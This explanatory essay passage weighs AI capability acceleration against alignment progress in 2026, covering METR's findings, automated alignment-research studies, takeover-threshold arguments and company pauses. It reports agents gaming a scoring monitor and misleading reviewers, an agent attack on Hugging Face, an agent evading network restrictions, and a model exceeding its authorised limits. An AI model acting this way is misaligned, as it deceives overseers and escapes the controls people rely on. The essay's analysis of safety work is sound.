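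The extra time from a delay is enough only if alignment research is nearly ready. Suppose dangerous systems are three years away and alignment methods will take four. A one-year delay is then enough, but if the methods will take ten years, even a two-year delay leaves them five years late. Some of the research may also require studying more capable systems, and a delay would postpone that work too.

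### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Models at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, have been improving faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

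METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, better models help produce still better ones sooner, and the doubling time could shrink. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The evidence for the headline figure is weaker than it first appears. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, yet progress only doubled. The staff may have overestimated the benefit, or AI may help little with some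 of the work that matters most.

### How large the alignment effort is

Nobody has a measure of progress in alignment equivalent to the time horizon for AI capabilities. Researchers can count papers and people, but a thousand papers might leave the central problem unsolved. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 per cent of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. That count is old, and its broad definition of safety included much work unrelated to superintelligence.

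OpenAI reports that the working weeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase among its major research areas. At that rate, the effort would double about every ten months, which is slower than the growth in task length. But the two figures measure different things. Twice as many researchers won't necessarily solve a problem twice as fast, and a single good idea could help more than doubling the staff.

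Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, think progress in alignment is limited because the field has more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. AI could relieve that shortage. They built AI agents to work on a problem people would face with a superintelligence, how to train a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) places this work within the larger question of whether AI can speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up the development of more capable models.

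### AI systems as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most extensive test so far. It covered ten known failures, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistakes, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and covertly gaining access or resources. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, invented training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt used one chip for about 30 minutes. The agents saw one another's results and kept trying until they stopped improving or reached 48 hours.

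Each method received a score on several benchmarks, equal to the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If a model was honest in 60 per cent of test cases before training and 80 per cent after it, the method closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, so a method scored above zero only if it improved the model on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

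The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, including when each failure was tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. With few exceptions, they also persisted when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in open-ended conversations. When agents could target only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

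Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was also chosen as the best of about 150, which favours lucky scores. If all 150 were equally good and random noise typically moved a score by two points, the winner would still score about five points too high.

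In a smaller study, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on the audit, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging because people would like each generation of AI to help align the next. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the gap in ability between the two models was far smaller than the one between people and a superintelligence.

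Some agents cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor could count only the cheating it recognised, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

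The title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The method needs a score for the agent to improve, so it offers little against a failure nobody has seen yet. Anthropic adds in its summary that audits only approximate real misbehaviour, and that the team didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

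### Safety assessments that are convincing but wrong

Automated research could make people too confident even if no AI was trying to deceive them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers estimate whether the next one secretly pursues goals of its own. Many steps in such an estimate have no clear test. For example, someone has to judge how much can be learned about a highly capable model from an experiment on a far less capable, small one that was deliberately trained to misbehave.

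People may make consistent mistakes when they judge alignment research. An AI trained to produce research that people approve of will then tend to make the mistakes they don't notice. Other sciences can recover from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But if researchers are overconfident in their judgement of a superintelligence, nobody might be able to correct the mistake afterwards.

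Combining the evidence is hard as well. Suppose ten studies find no sign that an AI is dangerous, and each would have missed a dangerous AI 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is

0.3¹⁰,

or about 1 in 170,000. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption about how AI systems behave, in which case they all fail. The chance of missing the danger is then about 1 in 20. The danger is greater if copies of one model write all the studies.

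Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. One is to train AI on research tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to similar tasks they can't. The other is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones, perhaps by having two AI systems argue opposite sides. Nobody has shown that either is reliable enough. Researchers could test the second method by seeing whether it helps non-experts reach answers that experts already know. This would show whether people can supervise work they couldn't do themselves, though the gap between an expert and a superintelligence may be much larger than the gap between a non-expert and an expert.

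Alignment research is not mature by this standard. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers can now reliably test alignment methods only on systems weaker than humans, and that these systems often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning. The same difficulty would arise for Scientist AI, since someone would have to confirm that a predictor more capable than its examiners had no goals.

### When automation favours safety

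Automation helps most where a computer can check the result, so it will probably speed up capability research more than alignment research. Suppose AI does checkable work ten times as fast as people, and that such work makes up 90 per cent of capability research but only 50 per cent of alignment research. If the remaining work continues at its current speed, capability research becomes 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only 1.8 times. The percentages are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues agree that alignment research includes more work without clear tests than capability research does.

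Companies can offset this disadvantage by choosing what their AI works on. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of the AI model and $150 an hour for each human researcher. At those rates, a million dollars would buy about 6,700 human hours or 250,000 agent hours, not counting the cost of the chips used in training. If a company held back its next model and set the current one to work on alignment, a year's delay could produce far more research than it could have a few years ago. The benefit depends on whether people can tell which results are right.

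Safety research is also easier to share. Anthropic released the software from Chen's experiment so that other developers could use it, but redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping competitors move faster. If companies continue to publish safety methods and keep capability advances secret, the safety methods should spread faster.

Customers will pay for some alignment too. A law firm doesn't want an AI that invents cases, so developers can earn money by preventing such errors. They have less commercial reason to study failures that would appear only in systems much more capable than today's, where failure would matter most.

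### Whether the danger threshold rises

Grace's critics argue that even if she is right to doubt that slightly superhuman AI could take control, the problem is only postponed. People want to cure every disease and outdo their competitors, so they will keep building more capable systems until one can take control. Showing that a particular level of AI is safe doesn't help for long if companies soon go past it.

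One reply is that the level of capability an AI would need to take control isn't fixed. People learn from experience with AI, improve their methods, and can use some AI systems to check others, so an AI that could have taken over the world in 2022 might have no chance against the better defenses of 2030. Similarly, a modern soldier with a machine gun could defeat a crowd of medieval swordsmen, but no soldier can take over a modern country alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too.

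The two sides disagree about rates. Imagine that taking control requires 100 times the ability of today's best AI, and that ability grows eightfold each year. The time until an AI can take control depends on how quickly defences raise the requirement:

| Growth in the ability required | Time until AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years |
| Doubles each year | 3.3 years |
| Rises eightfold each year | Never |

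Nobody can measure either quantity in such units, but the calculation shows why neither side can win the argument just by pointing out that the quantity it emphasizes will grow. The critics expect AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it. They accept that the outcome may depend on whether AI systems can reliably check one another, which depends on whether those systems would cooperate against people.

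The critics have a stronger point about sudden failure. Trial and error works when people can notice and fix problems. A method might work on every system people test and then fail on the first one that can hide its intentions. Years of steady improvement would then have raised the threshold less than people believed. The reply is more convincing for dangers that show up early in weak systems, such as careless cyberattacks, because defenders can practise on them.

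### Whether companies slow down for safety

A company may also skip available safety work if it would lose customers by waiting. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a less careful competitor may overtake a company that pauses alone. But it means Anthropic no longer promises to pause when competitive pressure is greatest.

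Later that year companies did pause. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the incident METR investigated in August. After the attack, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around network restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

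Shelving a flagship product is expensive, so these steps show that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. But most of them followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies, so they are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that hasn't yet appeared. The pauses with known lengths were also short. At a doubling time of four months, two weeks without progress leaves task length only about 8 per cent lower than it would have been. Meanwhile, AI-assisted research continued to grow. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September.

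Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and for companies and governments to coordinate the pace of development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, so the company would have to halve it to return to its earlier speed. The acceleration began about eleven months before Amodei's essay, so the finding doesn't show that he was insincere.

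### Promises and laws

Anthropic still has a commitment tied to the speed of its research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

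In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in a comment that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the company would publish its own analysis. Outside reviewers can challenge Anthropic's judgement, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, controls much of the evidence and decides what to do next.

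Most of the promises made in 2026 have this weakness. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is binding. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop more capable systems. A company could comply while the length of the tasks its AI can do grows eightfold each year.
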